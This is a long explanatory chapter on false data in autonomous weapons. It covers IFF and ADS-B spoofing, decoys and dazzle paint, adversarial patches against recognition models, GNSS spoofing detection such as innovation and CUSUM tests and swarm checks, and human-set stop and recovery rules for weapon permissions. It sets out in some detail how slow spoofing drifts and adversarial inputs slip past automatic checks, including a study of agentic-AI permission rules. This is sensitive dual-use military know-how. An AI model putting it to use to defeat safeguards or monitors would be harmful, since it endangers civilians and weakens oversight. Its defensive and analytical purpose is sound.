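IFF supplies an identity for a radar track. The defender's equipment sends a coded question, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply, which puts a friendly symbol on the screen. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of identity than a valid one. The aircraft may be hostile, but it may also be civilian, or friendly with a transponder that is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Jamming can block the question or the reply, and a wrong clock can also prevent a valid reply if the code depends on the time. Software that treats "no reply" as "hostile" can therefore lead a weapon to attack friendly or civilian aircraft. IFF failures have contributed to shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

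If the defender's own equipment is faulty, the screen may show several aircraft changing from friendly to unknown at the same time. A single silent aircraft is harder to interpret, but its route, height and speed may fit a planned friendly flight, and somebody may be able to reach the pilot by voice.

A friendly IFF reply identifies an aircraft, but a position reported under that identity may still be wrong. In civil aviation, aircraft broadcast their identity and position through a system called ADS-B. The position comes entirely from the aircraft's satellite receiver, and OPSGROUP warns that a spoofed aircraft may broadcast a false position under its true identity. Controllers can detect the error by comparing the broadcast position with radar. Other pilots may see the aircraft in the wrong place on their displays unless it is within about 40 nautical miles, where their collision-avoidance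 equipment can check its position. An air-defence operator who uses broadcast positions to fill gaps in IFF needs the same radar comparison.

None of this helps the operator over the wood. Farm lorries have no transponders, and neither do villagers.

### Camera images and recognition models

A recognition model learns from many labelled photographs which visual features go with which objects. It then scores a new image against each label on its list. If a score passes a set threshold, the software draws a box around the object and, in an autonomous weapon, may start the attack. The operator might see "air-defence radar, 94%". In a typical model, this score measures only how well the image fits that label compared with the others on the list, but it is easy to misread as a 94% chance that the radar is real. If the list contains radars and lorries but no plywood radars, a good plywood radar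 can score 94%.

Ordinary faults tend to be easier to see. Fog, glare or a dirty lens often lower the scores or make the label flicker between two objects. Distance has a similar effect. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

**Decoys in the field.** A model labels a decoy confidently because the decoy has the features the model learned. *UK sends Ukraine "Ikea-style" flat-packed decoys to mislead Russians* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that Britain supplies up to 30 dummies, printed with images of the actual equipment, for each real vehicle. A British officer involved said a person could be "quite easily fooled" by them. *Ukraine's decoy tanks trick Russian forces* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) described inflatable Leopard tanks that also look authentic on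 infrared and radar, and UNITED24 Media reported in February 2026 that many decoys have heat signatures closely resembling those of real vehicles.

An operator looking at a still picture of such a decoy has little advantage over the model. The clues are in the surroundings and in what happens over time. A vehicle that weighs many tonnes should leave tracks in soft ground, and a working radar needs a crew who come and go. A target can also be suspiciously easy to find. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) reported on 2 December that Russian troops place dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that they hide much better. (Careless crews park in the open too, so this clue is weak by itself.)

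Russian operators face the same problem. *Без права на ошибку* (Kolesnikov, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes a screen full of heat signatures, antenna masts and the outline of an armoured vehicle. According to the report, the operator knows that only two of the targets are real. A state newspaper has reason to praise its country's soldiers, so the report is better evidence that operators face such screens than that they read them correctly.

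Some recent decoys are aimed specifically at machines. In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported that Russian forces were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones with machine vision. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) covered the same practice in English. These reports are evidence that Russian troops expect the trick to work, but they give no success rate. LB.ua's October interview with Maksym Savanevskyi of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law covered both the declining effect of jamming on AI-guided drones and the value of dummy targets. The two subjects are related because a dummy can still mislead a drone that needs no radio signal.

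Deception is only one possible reason for an autonomous weapon to hit the wrong thing. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that an AI system on the drone had chosen the target, according to LB.ua. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software. These findings show that software selected the target, but not whether it mislabelled the petrol station or correctly identified it as the kind of object it had been told to find.

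**Unfamiliar paint.** In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian lorries painted with zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like patterns. In the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the model's training images. The model would usually give them no label or a low score, so a drone searching for lorries would fly past. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the model on striped lorries, after which the painters can change the pattern.

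How well the paint works is uncertain. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) quotes an assessment that it depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras. The paint may not affect infrared cameras at all, as TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* points out, and human operators can see the stripes very easily. That is a serious drawback, because people still flew the drones on the battlefield in July, according to the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). TWZ also suggests that a drone could learn to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But such a drone could mistake a civilian lorry painted the same way for a target.

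**Adversarial inputs in the laboratory.** An adversarial input is a pattern or object designed to make a recognition model err. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), by the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik, describes an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that looked ordinary to people. Google's image classifier consistently labelled it "rifle" with high confidence, even when the researchers rotated and flipped it. In other experiments, small stickers caused a model to misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a printed T-shirt prevented a model from detecting its wearer.

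Kwik then imagines an enemy handing out such turtles at a market, after which automatic sentry guns shoot the villagers who carry them home. He considers this possible with current technology, but the scenario is fictional and the experiment only partly supports it. The researchers could study the classifier and adapt the turtle to it. An enemy would usually have to guess which model a weapon uses, and the weapon's camera might see the object from far away, through dust, for a second or two. Wilson and Donnelly write that armed forces already place adversarial patterns on military equipment, but they cite other academic work, not an observed attack. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage may be the strongest reason to expect field use, because anyone who recovers readable recognition software from a crashed drone can study it much as the researchers studied Google's.

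Operators can do more about an error that a person can see. Anyone can see that a turtle is not a rifle, so looking at the picture behind the label is a strong check on that kind of adversarial object. It is a much weaker check on a decoy, which a skilled manufacturer has designed to look real to a person. If the software sends the operator only a symbol on a map, for instance to save bandwidth, the operator cannot make this check for either one.

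### When the displays agree

The table summarises the false versions of each feed, which are generally harder to notice than the lost ones.

| Feed | What the weapon may do with false data | Signs on the operator's screen | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Fly to and search the wrong place | Impossible speed, jumping clock, two heights that differ; with a slow drift, perhaps nothing | Purely inertial position, landmarks in the video, outside radar |
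| Data link and video | Ignore a command, or act on an old one | Still picture with changing readings, late time stamps, no acknowledgement | Independent clock, second drone, voice contact |
| Radar tracks | Fire at a decoy or at clutter | Abrupt or impossible movement; with a decoy aircraft, often nothing | Camera or another type of sensor |
| IFF | Treat a friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile | Many friendly symbols vanish together, or one aircraft stays silent | Flight plans, route and height, voice contact |
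| Camera and recognition model | Attack a decoy or a wrongly labelled object, or miss a real target | Flickering label, or a label that does not fit the picture; with a good decoy, a steady high score | A person looking at the image, thermal camera, observation over time |

The last column helps only if the second source is independent of the first. Suppose two position estimates are each wrong one time in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about one time in 400, and they will rarely be wrong by the same amount. If both come from the same satellite receiver, they're wrong together one time in 20 and always agree.

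The operator whose munition appears to be over the wood could easily miss such a connection. If spoofing has put the munition 600 metres west of where its software places it, the software will also misplace any vehicle the camera finds, because it calculates the vehicle's coordinates from the munition's supposed position and the camera's angle. Here it places the vehicle 600 metres too far east, inside the wood. The map then shows the munition over the wood, the vehicle in it, and the village at a safe distance, as the reconnaissance report said. All three displays use the same false position. The raw video, which has no coordinates on it, is the only thing on the screen that could reveal the error, and only if the operator compares it with a picture of the real wood.

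Recognition models can share errors too. A second munition sent to confirm the label will probably make the same mistake if it uses the same model and sees the decoy from the same side. A different model, or a person who hasn't yet seen the first label, would be a better check. Reports have the same weakness. Two headquarters may both confirm a radar in the wood because they received the same hour-old report from one aircraft.

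A decoy vehicle with the right shape, heat and radar reflection can make an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar all show the same false target, even though they measure different things and share no receiver. Adding a fourth sensor that also looks at the decoy from outside may not help much. The operator needs evidence of what the vehicle does, such as whether it moves or whether a crew works on it, and gathering that evidence takes time.

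Besides taking time, an independent check can reveal who holds a position. In January 2025 Maurin made a false radio call from his command post, pretending to be in a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to search the trench. By his account, the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the men to verify it. They were right to check a suspicious message in person, but the search showed the Ukrainians who held the trench.

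## How automatic checks detect false data and what they miss

An integrity check uses data the weapon already has, and software can often run it in less than a second, whereas sending a second drone or calling a patrol takes minutes. Each check can detect only false data that differ from real data in a particular way. *Spoof Detection and Mitigation Technologies* (Lo, 2020), a Stanford briefing for a Pentagon information centre, therefore advised designers to combine several checks to suit the application.

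### Signal strength

Satellite signals are very faint when they arrive, and a false signal usually has to be stronger than the real one to take its place. Two readings inside the receiver can reveal this. The first is the automatic gain control, which turns the amplifier down when more radio energy reaches the antenna. The second is the strength of each satellite's signal relative to the noise. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of detection methods for phones, describes how software can combine the two. When the gain falls, the likely cause is jamming if the satellite signals weaken and spoofing if they get stronger. Weak signals without a fall in gain suggest that something is blocking the sky.

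This check depends on the false signal being noticeably stronger than the real one. According to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), the strength of real GPS signals normally varies so much that a false one must be far stronger than expected before the receiver can detect it. Very strong interference also drives the gain control to its limit, after which its reading no longer shows how much interference there is.

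Software can also check how signal strengths change over a few seconds. Signals from real satellites arrive by different paths, so their strengths vary separately. False signals sent from one antenna tend to rise and fall together. This check detects a problem and identifies which signals to discard, but it assumes that the enemy uses a single antenna.

The survey also describes tests in which 18 phones were much more likely to accept a false position than three phones were in an earlier study. This time the researchers jammed the real signals first, though they also changed the false position. If a satellite warning clears after a minute of jamming, the operator should therefore be suspicious of the new position.

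### Agreement among satellites

A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error. If it receives eight, it has four spare measurements, and a false distance to one satellite will not fit the others. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) measures this misfit.

The consistency check works when most of the signals are real, or when the false ones contradict each other. If an enemy replaces all eight signals with a consistent set, they all give the same wrong position and the check misses the attack. Lo judges that power checks are good against strong false signals, while checks of consistency and signal quality are good against false signals about as strong as the real ones. Running both kinds of check makes a receiver harder to deceive than running either alone.

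### Cryptographic authentication

The European Galileo satellites add cryptographic codes to their public navigation messages so that a receiver can verify that the messages came from Galileo. In January 2025 this was the only such service in operation, according to *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025).

The codes do not authenticate the arrival times from which the receiver calculates its position. An enemy can therefore record a genuine signal and retransmit it later, so that the codes are valid but the arrival time is false. To limit this, a receiver needs its own clock, closely synchronised with Galileo's. The 2025 paper describes attacks that first corrupt this clock, so that the receiver accepts old messages as current.

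Armed forces also use encrypted signals, which an enemy cannot forge without the key. Lo notes that this requires equipment that can keep the key secret, which is difficult for a munition that may land unexploded on enemy territory. Encryption alone also does not prevent an enemy from relaying a real signal with a delay.

### The innovation test

The checks above examine only the satellite signals, but another approach compares those signals with the weapon's movement. Lo shows data from a 2016 flight in which a cheap accelerometer and a GPS receiver recorded almost the same vertical accelerations at each bump. To pass this check, a spoofer would have to imitate bumps it cannot predict. In very smooth flight, there is less movement to compare.

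Navigation software usually makes the comparison with positions. It takes the last estimated position, adds the movement that the accelerometers and gyroscopes have measured since, and so predicts the next position. The *innovation* is the gap between this prediction and the position that the satellite receiver then reports. Some gap is normal, because both positions contain errors. The software therefore squares the gap and scales it by the expected error:

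score = (east gap² + north gap²) ÷ (standard error)²

Suppose the standard error is 5 metres on each axis. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, the score averages 2 and exceeds 13.8 (−2 ln 0.001 for two axes) in one test out of a thousand. A designer who accepts that false-alarm rate sets the threshold at 13.8. If spoofing moves the reported position by 30 metres at once, the jump contributes 30² ÷ 5² = 36 to the score and will almost certainly set off the alarm. A jump of 18.6 metres is just enough to reach the threshold by itself.

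A slow drift is much harder to detect. After each test, the software moves its own estimate towards the reported position by a fraction of the gap between them. This fraction is the filter's gain, here 0.2. If the false position drifts by 1 metre per update, the first gap is 1 metre, and the software closes 0.2 metres of it. The next metre of drift widens the remaining 0.8 metres to 1.8, and the following one widens the gap to 2.44. The gap levels off at 5 metres, where the software closes 1 metre per update, as much as the drift adds.

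A steady gap of 5 metres adds only 5² ÷ 5² = 1 to the score, raising its average to 3. At one update a second, the false position moves 600 metres in ten minutes, as in the attack on the radar, and the software's estimate follows a few metres behind.

The drift raises the chance that any one test exceeds the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.7%. But each of these alarms looks the same as a false one, and false alarms are common. At one test a second, a 0.1% rate produces about 3.6 false alarms an hour. The 40-kilometre flight to the wood takes 22 minutes at 30 metres per second, so about three in four such flights would have at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 16.4 would reduce false alarms to one an hour, and a jump of just over 20 metres would still trigger an alarm, but drifts would become even harder to detect.

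Real errors also don't follow a bell curve exactly. The phone survey describes an innovation test that reliably detected strong spoofing on three phones. But the innovations also grew when signals were weak or bounced off buildings, which made it hard to keep false alarms rare.

### Adding up small gaps

Squaring the gap discards its direction, which is the best evidence of a drift. Random errors push the reported position east about as often as west, while a steady drift always pushes it the same way. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the direction. At each update, the software adds the gap, measured in standard errors, to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. It resets the total to zero if it falls below zero and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit.

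With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, the steady 5-metre gap counts as one standard error and adds 0.5 to the running total at each update. The formula in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) gives an alarm after 11 updates. Because the gap takes time to reach 5 metres, the alarm comes about 17 updates after the drift began, ignoring random errors. By then the false position has moved 17 metres instead of 600.

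A total for one direction produces about four false alarms an hour with these settings, roughly as many as the single test. The software needs four totals to cover east, west, north and south, so it also needs a somewhat higher limit to keep false alarms down. The higher limit delays detection by a few seconds.

Baweja's formula also shows that the method can miss a very slow drift. If the gap is no larger than the allowance, the total never grows. With noisy data it would still cross the limit sometimes, but for a very slow drift hardly more often than with no drift at all. A drift of 10 centimetres per second moves the munition only 60 metres in ten minutes, so such a slow drift is a greater danger to a drone that stays up all day than to a munition with a 22-minute flight.

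Accumulating evidence does not necessarily help. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, add up squared scores, giving older ones less weight, and raise the threshold in proportion, so in effect the alarm goes off only when a weighted average of recent scores exceeds the threshold for a single test. This suppresses false alarms caused by noise. But in the example, the drift produces an average of 3 against a threshold of 13.8, so it would escape detection even more easily than before.

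*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) provides better evidence for accumulation. Park and Yoo ran real autopilot software in simulated flights while the satellite position drifted by 2 to 20 centimetres per second. The autopilot's built-in alarms did not go off. A separate test, which smoothed the recorded innovations over time, detected the drift in all 20 runs at each speed tested. It also gave a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, but ten runs are too few to establish a reliable false-alarm rate.

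### Positions that use no satellites

The ordinary innovation test misses the drift because the software keeps correcting its prediction with false positions. A second estimate that never uses satellite data is unaffected by them, so the gap between the two estimates keeps growing by a metre every second.

An inertial estimate also drifts, and Wan and colleagues point out that its expected error grows without limit once satellite positions are gone, so the test has to divide the gap by this growing error. After ten minutes, a gap of 600 metres exceeds the threshold only if the standard error of the comparison is below about 160 metres on each axis. A good inertial system may be that accurate, but a small munition with cheap sensors in an unmeasured crosswind may not be.

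A camera that matches the ground with stored images doesn't have this problem, because each successful match gives a fresh position. If the standard error of the comparison were 20 metres, a gap of 74 metres would be enough for detection, however long the munition had been flying. The drift would reach that gap in a little over a minute. This assumes that the camera has a clear view of the ground, that the stored images are current and that the software has not matched one clearing to an image of another.

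### When a whole swarm moves together

Other munitions may also serve as a reference. Drones in a swarm can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with the distances between their reported positions. If spoofing affects one drone, its reported position will not match the measured distances.

Park and Yoo studied spoofing that shifts every reported position in a swarm by the same amount. If two drones 5 metres apart both report positions 10 metres too far east, their reported positions are still 5 metres apart. Comparing positions and distances within the swarm therefore cannot reveal the error, however many drones take part. When Park and Yoo reproduced one published check of this type, it flagged one attack in 60. They had set it to give false alarms 5% of the time, so it did no better than chance.

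A swarm can detect a shift common to all its drones if at least one has a reliable absolute reference, meaning a position obtained without satellites, for instance from a camera that recognises known landmarks. Finding the whole swarm's true position requires at least three drones with such references, and they must not be in a straight line. This is because the measured distances between drones determine only the formation's shape, not its location, its orientation or whether it is mirrored.

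In 20 simulated runs, four of the eight drones had such a reference. Spoofing displaced the swarm by about 10 metres without setting off any built-in alarm. Park and Yoo's method located the other four drones with a median error of 0.39 metres.

An attack can be detected only if it is faster than the reference's own drift. In the simulations, the slowest detectable attack was about 2.7 times as fast as that drift, plus 1.3 centimetres per second for noise. Most of the references must also be correct. The error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of them were false and 2.27 metres when half were. Park and Yoo used no radio transmitters and flew no drones, so their results show what the geometry allows but don't measure how well a real swarm would do.

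An exactly equal shift is also an idealised case. Park and Yoo's November follow-up, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), cites an earlier proof that shifting five or more receivers equally would require transmitters as far away as the satellites. Park and Yoo calculated that a transmitter 5 kilometres away leaves a trace in the signals' arrival times equivalent to 20 to 40 centimetres of distance across a swarm 90 metres wide. By pooling their raw measurements, 16 simulated drones detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods in straight flight, while RAIM on each separate drone detected it in at most 7%. When the swarm turned in formation and had very precise receivers, the pooled test detected the attack every time.

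Those figures are based on the assumption that receiver errors change randomly from one second to the next. When errors persisted for two seconds or more, the uncorrected test raised a false alarm in at least 88% of periods. Correcting for this returned the false-alarm rate to its earlier level but reduced detection in straight flight to 12% or less. Even a correct alarm shows only that a transmitter is nearby, so the swarm still needs an absolute reference to find its true position.

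### Adversarial inputs in camera images

Checks on camera images are harder to design because no equation predicts what the edge of a wood should look like. Most research concerns adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to cause errors in image recognition.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects such patches by the dense cluster of strong responses they often produce in the model's first layer. It counts and measures the clusters at 20 levels of strength, and a small neural network uses the pattern to classify the image as containing a patch or not. A single fixed cutoff would be easier to evade, since an attacker could design a patch that stays just below it.

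The researchers tested SpaNN on photographs of people and everyday objects, using YOLOv2, a fairly old recognition model. They added either a patch that SpaNN had not seen in training, covering a fifth of the box around each object, or two smaller ones with the same total area. Among the images where the attack made the model miss an object, SpaNN classified between 86% and 95% correctly, compared with 53% to 93% for four competing methods. Patches designed to evade SpaNN lost their effect on the recognition model faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them.

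*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, had less encouraging results. It tested 11 defences, not including SpaNN, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, and scored how well recognition models found people, with 100 as a perfect score. With patches present, the models averaged 31 without a defence and 77 with the best one. Another defence reached 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, in which time the munition would fly 900 metres.

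Most defences barely helped against patches that looked like natural pictures, though these patches did less damage in the first place. Attackers who knew how a defence worked could often get past it.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away. The defences performed worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly. The slow defence, which had done well on pasted patches, often misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image. The patches became less effective with distance, so they may be less of a threat to a munition whose camera is much further from its target.

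Training on more patches helps, but it has limits. Zheng and colleagues improved several defences by an average of 15 points this way. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained the newer YOLOv10 model against a patch, then designed another patch against the improved model. Each round made the model more robust, but its performance against the next patch recovered only partly.

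None of these figures is a good estimate of how well a detector would work on a munition over a wood, because the images are mostly ordinary photographs and the main tests concern patches that hide people. In the attack on the radar, the more dangerous error would be confidently identifying a farm lorry as the radar. A patch detector would also not help against a plywood decoy of a radar, because the decoy contains no adversarial pattern.

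### What an alert means

Suppose a set of checks detects 95% of contaminated missions and gives a false alert on 5% of clean ones. The probability that an alert is right depends on how many missions are contaminated, so it is not necessarily 95%. The table shows what happens in 1,000 missions on a quiet front, where 2% are contaminated, and near an active spoofer, where 30% are.

| Per 1,000 missions | 2% contaminated | 30% contaminated |
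|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 19 | 285 |
| False alerts | 49 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 28% | 89% |
| Contaminated missions without an alert | 1 | 15 |

The equipment is identical in both columns. On the quiet front there are so many clean missions that even a small share of false alerts outnumbers the correct ones. An operator there would be wrong to treat an alert as proof, but it still raises the probability of contamination from 2% to 28%, which is ample reason to look at the raw video. (Whether operators actually respond this way is a matter for experiments, and designers must decide separately what the weapon does by itself after a failed check.)

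Adding more checks can make this better or worse. Lo notes that the simplest way to combine checks is to raise an alert whenever any one of them does. If five independent checks each gave false alerts on 5% of clean missions, together they would give false alerts on 23%. On the quiet front, at most 8% of the alerts would then be correct, even if the checks detected every contaminated mission.

If the software instead requires two independent checks to agree, 88% of the alerts there are correct, but the system detects 90% of contaminated missions, down from 95%. Lo recommends a statistical method that weighs the results of all the checks together, so that a strong result from one can count for more than weak results from several.

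The 95% detection rate could also fall, because engineers measure it with attacks they know about, and an enemy has every reason to look for others. Suppose a new method of spoofing reduces detection to 50% near the active spoofer. Of the 815 missions without an alert, 150 would then be contaminated, or 18%, compared with about 2% at the original detection rate. The operator's screen would look the same in both cases.

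## Setting limits before launch: when to stop and when to resume

An alert about bad data is useful only if someone has already decided what should happen next. Engineers decide what the software can check and which actions it can block. The commander sets limits for each attack. The operator enters those limits and needs to know which ones the weapon will enforce by itself if the data link fails.

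### Area, time and types of target

American weapons that choose their own targets have long had such limits, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a think-tank paper by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work. They attack only objects that match a library of approved targets, within a set search area and for a set time. An earlier version of the UN experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would add a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. That version also reserves significant changes to the mission for people, so a munition that lost ten minutes to jamming could not extend its own search time by ten minutes.

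The size of the area matters because each additional vehicle in it could be mistaken for a target. Suppose there are two lorries per square kilometre, and the recognition model mistakes one lorry in 200 for an air-defence radar. A two-kilometre square around the wood contains eight lorries, so the chance of at least one mistake is 4%. LOCAAS, an American munition designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could search about 160 square kilometres. With the same invented figures, it would meet 320 lorries and have an 80% chance of at least one mistake. The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it. By Work's account, its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something else to attack.

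The time limit depends partly on how far the target can move. An American anti-ship missile of the 1980s searched the whole area that its target could have reached since launch, which was practical at sea. A lorry-mounted radar that left the wood at 30 kilometres an hour just after the reconnaissance aircraft saw it could be 41 kilometres away when the munition arrives. The area it could have reached would cover more than 5,000 square kilometres, including many villages. The commander does better to limit the search to the wood and accept that the munition may find nothing.

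Engineers also have to protect the limits from false data. If the munition gets the time from its satellite receiver, an attacker who spoofs the signal could set the clock back and extend the search. A simple timer that starts at launch avoids this.

### Which feeds each action needs

In August 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, published a proposal for such rules with the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Oktenli separates legal authority, which only people have, from a weapon's permissions, meaning the actions its software may take without new human input. For each action, engineers would list the evidence that must be sound. If a feed failed, the weapon would lose only the permissions that depend on it.

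To keep circling, the munition over the wood needs only its inertial sensors, its altimeter and a rough position. To track a vehicle, it needs a clear, current picture but no map position, because the software only has to keep the vehicle in the frame. An attack requires much more evidence. The position must be accurate enough to show that the vehicle is inside the permitted area and far enough from the houses. The picture must be recent, the label must have stayed the same for some time, and any approval from the operator must apply to this vehicle.

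The less accurately the munition's position is known, the less of the area it can use. If its position may be wrong by 600 metres in any direction, it is certain to be inside the two-kilometre square only when its computed position lies in a central square 800 metres wide, which is 16% of the area. At an uncertainty of one kilometre, none of the area is usable. An unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres per second produces a one-kilometre error in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The commander could therefore order the munition to stop searching if it has had neither a trustworthy satellite position nor a recognised landmark for three minutes.

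### Stop conditions

That order is a stop condition, which is set before launch and determines when the weapon or its operator must break off the attack. Software can apply it because it specifies a time and two kinds of evidence. An instruction to stop "if navigation seems unreliable" would depend on the judgement of someone watching, and nobody is watching after the link fails.

An operator can break off an attack by pausing or cancelling it, and the choice should depend on how good the evidence is. On the quiet front in the earlier example, most alerts were false. If every alert there cancelled the attack, the commander would lose 5% of the clean missions to false alerts. If an alert only paused the attack while the operator compared the raw video with a map, a false one would use a minute or two of fuel. The operator could then cancel if the video disagreed with the map, or if they could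 not settle the question before a deadline.

Conditions that react only to sudden changes have a serious weakness. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that sets a software agent's permissions according to a score for its condition, in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. It lowers them at once if the score drops by more than 0.1 between two readings, and raises them one level after three good readings in a row. In 100 simulated runs with a sudden failure, this rule reacted immediately, while a rule that also waited for three readings before lowering permissions reacted two intervals later.

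The researchers then spread the same failure over 5 to 20 intervals, and the fast rule hardly ever reacted because the individual drops were too small to trigger it, however low the score eventually fell. It left the agent with too much permission for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 for the slower rule. The agents were software, not weapons, but a munition with this kind of rule would have the same problem with slow spoofing. A condition such as "stop if the satellite and camera positions differ by more than 100 metres" would catch a drift that "stop if the difference grows by 100 metres between readings" would miss.

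### When the data link fails

The weapon's response to a broken link matters most, because the operator can no longer correct a bad one. The table compares four responses for a munition near the village and for an air-defence battery that has lost contact with its headquarters.

| Response | Attack near civilians | Defence against incoming missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Defensible if the operator approved this vehicle and the camera has not lost it since | Usually the best choice, because any delay may cost lives |
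| Wait | Gives the link time to return, but uses fuel and lets the target leave | The missile arrives first |
| Return | Saves the munition, if its position is correct | A launcher cannot usefully leave; the nearest equivalent is to return control to its crew |
| Abort | Protects the village if the munition comes down harmlessly | Wastes an interceptor and may let the missile through |

Near the village, the case for continuing depends on what the operator did before the link failed. If the munition is already diving at a vehicle that the operator has examined and approved, losing the link adds little doubt about the target, though nobody can stop the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle. If the munition is still searching, no operator will have checked the next target it finds. It could circle away from the houses for a few minutes and return if the link stayed down. The wait needs a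 time limit, because an enemy could otherwise hold the munition there until it ran out of fuel, as Secret's soldiers did with Russian drones.

Returning or aborting can also go wrong if the munition has a false position. It may fly home to the wrong place while still armed, or try to crash in an empty field and hit a village instead. Disarming the warhead doesn't require knowing the position, so it is a better last resort than a chosen crash site. The UN draft allows for this by listing self-deactivation and self-neutralisation alongside self-destruction.

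Military practice seems to be moving towards continuing attacks rather than stopping them. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in August that drones without a constant live link had become fairly common in Ukraine. It also described a test in which drones reportedly had full authority to select and kill targets. That claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it.

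Work gives a more general argument for letting weapons continue. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each picks its own target within seconds. The air force would need 40 operators to supervise them all, and CNAS warns that requiring live supervision in every case might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. The argument is convincing for munitions that fall for a few seconds onto a group of targets that a person chose, but much weaker for a weapon that searches beside a village for 20 minutes, because civilians can move in that time and one operator can easily watch one screen.

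Delay is far more dangerous in missile defence. A missile flying at one kilometre per second covers 30 kilometres in half a minute. The American Patriot and Aegis systems have automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle, and can quickly return control to the crew. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but excludes time-critical defence. The exclusion is reasonable for an object that moves in a way only a ballistic missile can. It is harder to justify for slower tracks that could be friendly or civilian aircraft, so even a battery that continues without its headquarters needs a narrow list of targets.

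### Getting permission back

Suppose the weapon has correctly lost its permission to attack, and then the link briefly returns or a clean position reading arrives. The simplest software restores permission as soon as the reading crosses back over the threshold. If the reading hovers around the threshold, the software repeatedly withdraws and restores permission.

A recovery rule sets the evidence required before the weapon regains a permission it has lost. Oktenli's formula is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon would lose a permission as soon as any mandatory condition failed. Depending on the mission, regaining it would require evidence that stays good for some time, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from the operator, or a combination of these. Oktenli sets no universal waiting time, because a short-range defence under mass attack needs a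 different rule from a munition near civilians.

The restored permission would also depend on the data that justified it. Suppose the operator approves a vehicle, it drives behind some trees, and the camera picks up a vehicle on the other side. The approval should lapse, because the software has started a new track and the second vehicle may be a different one, such as a lorry. Oktenli would apply the same rule if the recognition model, the navigation solution or the camera frame changed before the attack. Taken literally, this would cancel the approval many times a second, each time the camera produced a new frame. A workable version would require an unbroken and recent series of frames.

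Testers usually check whether jamming or a decoy fools the weapon. Oktenli's last demand is that they also record which permissions it has at each moment of the attack, and test whether short bursts of interference can make it regain a permission too early. Pentagon rules already call for tests against jamming and adversarial inputs, but he says they do not explicitly make this record a standard measurement.

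The rules described here are proposals that have not been tested in practice. Oktenli's *HMAA*, a technical report from March 2026, describes software that calculates a permission score from operator quality, confidence in the context, the threat, and trust in the sensors. He evaluated it only in simulation and left hardware tests for later. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* gives more specific rules for a planned ground robot costing under $500. The robot loses a permission when a trust score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below 0.6. It regains the permission only when the score is above 0.8 and a minimum wait has passed. Physical testing had not begun when he described the robot.

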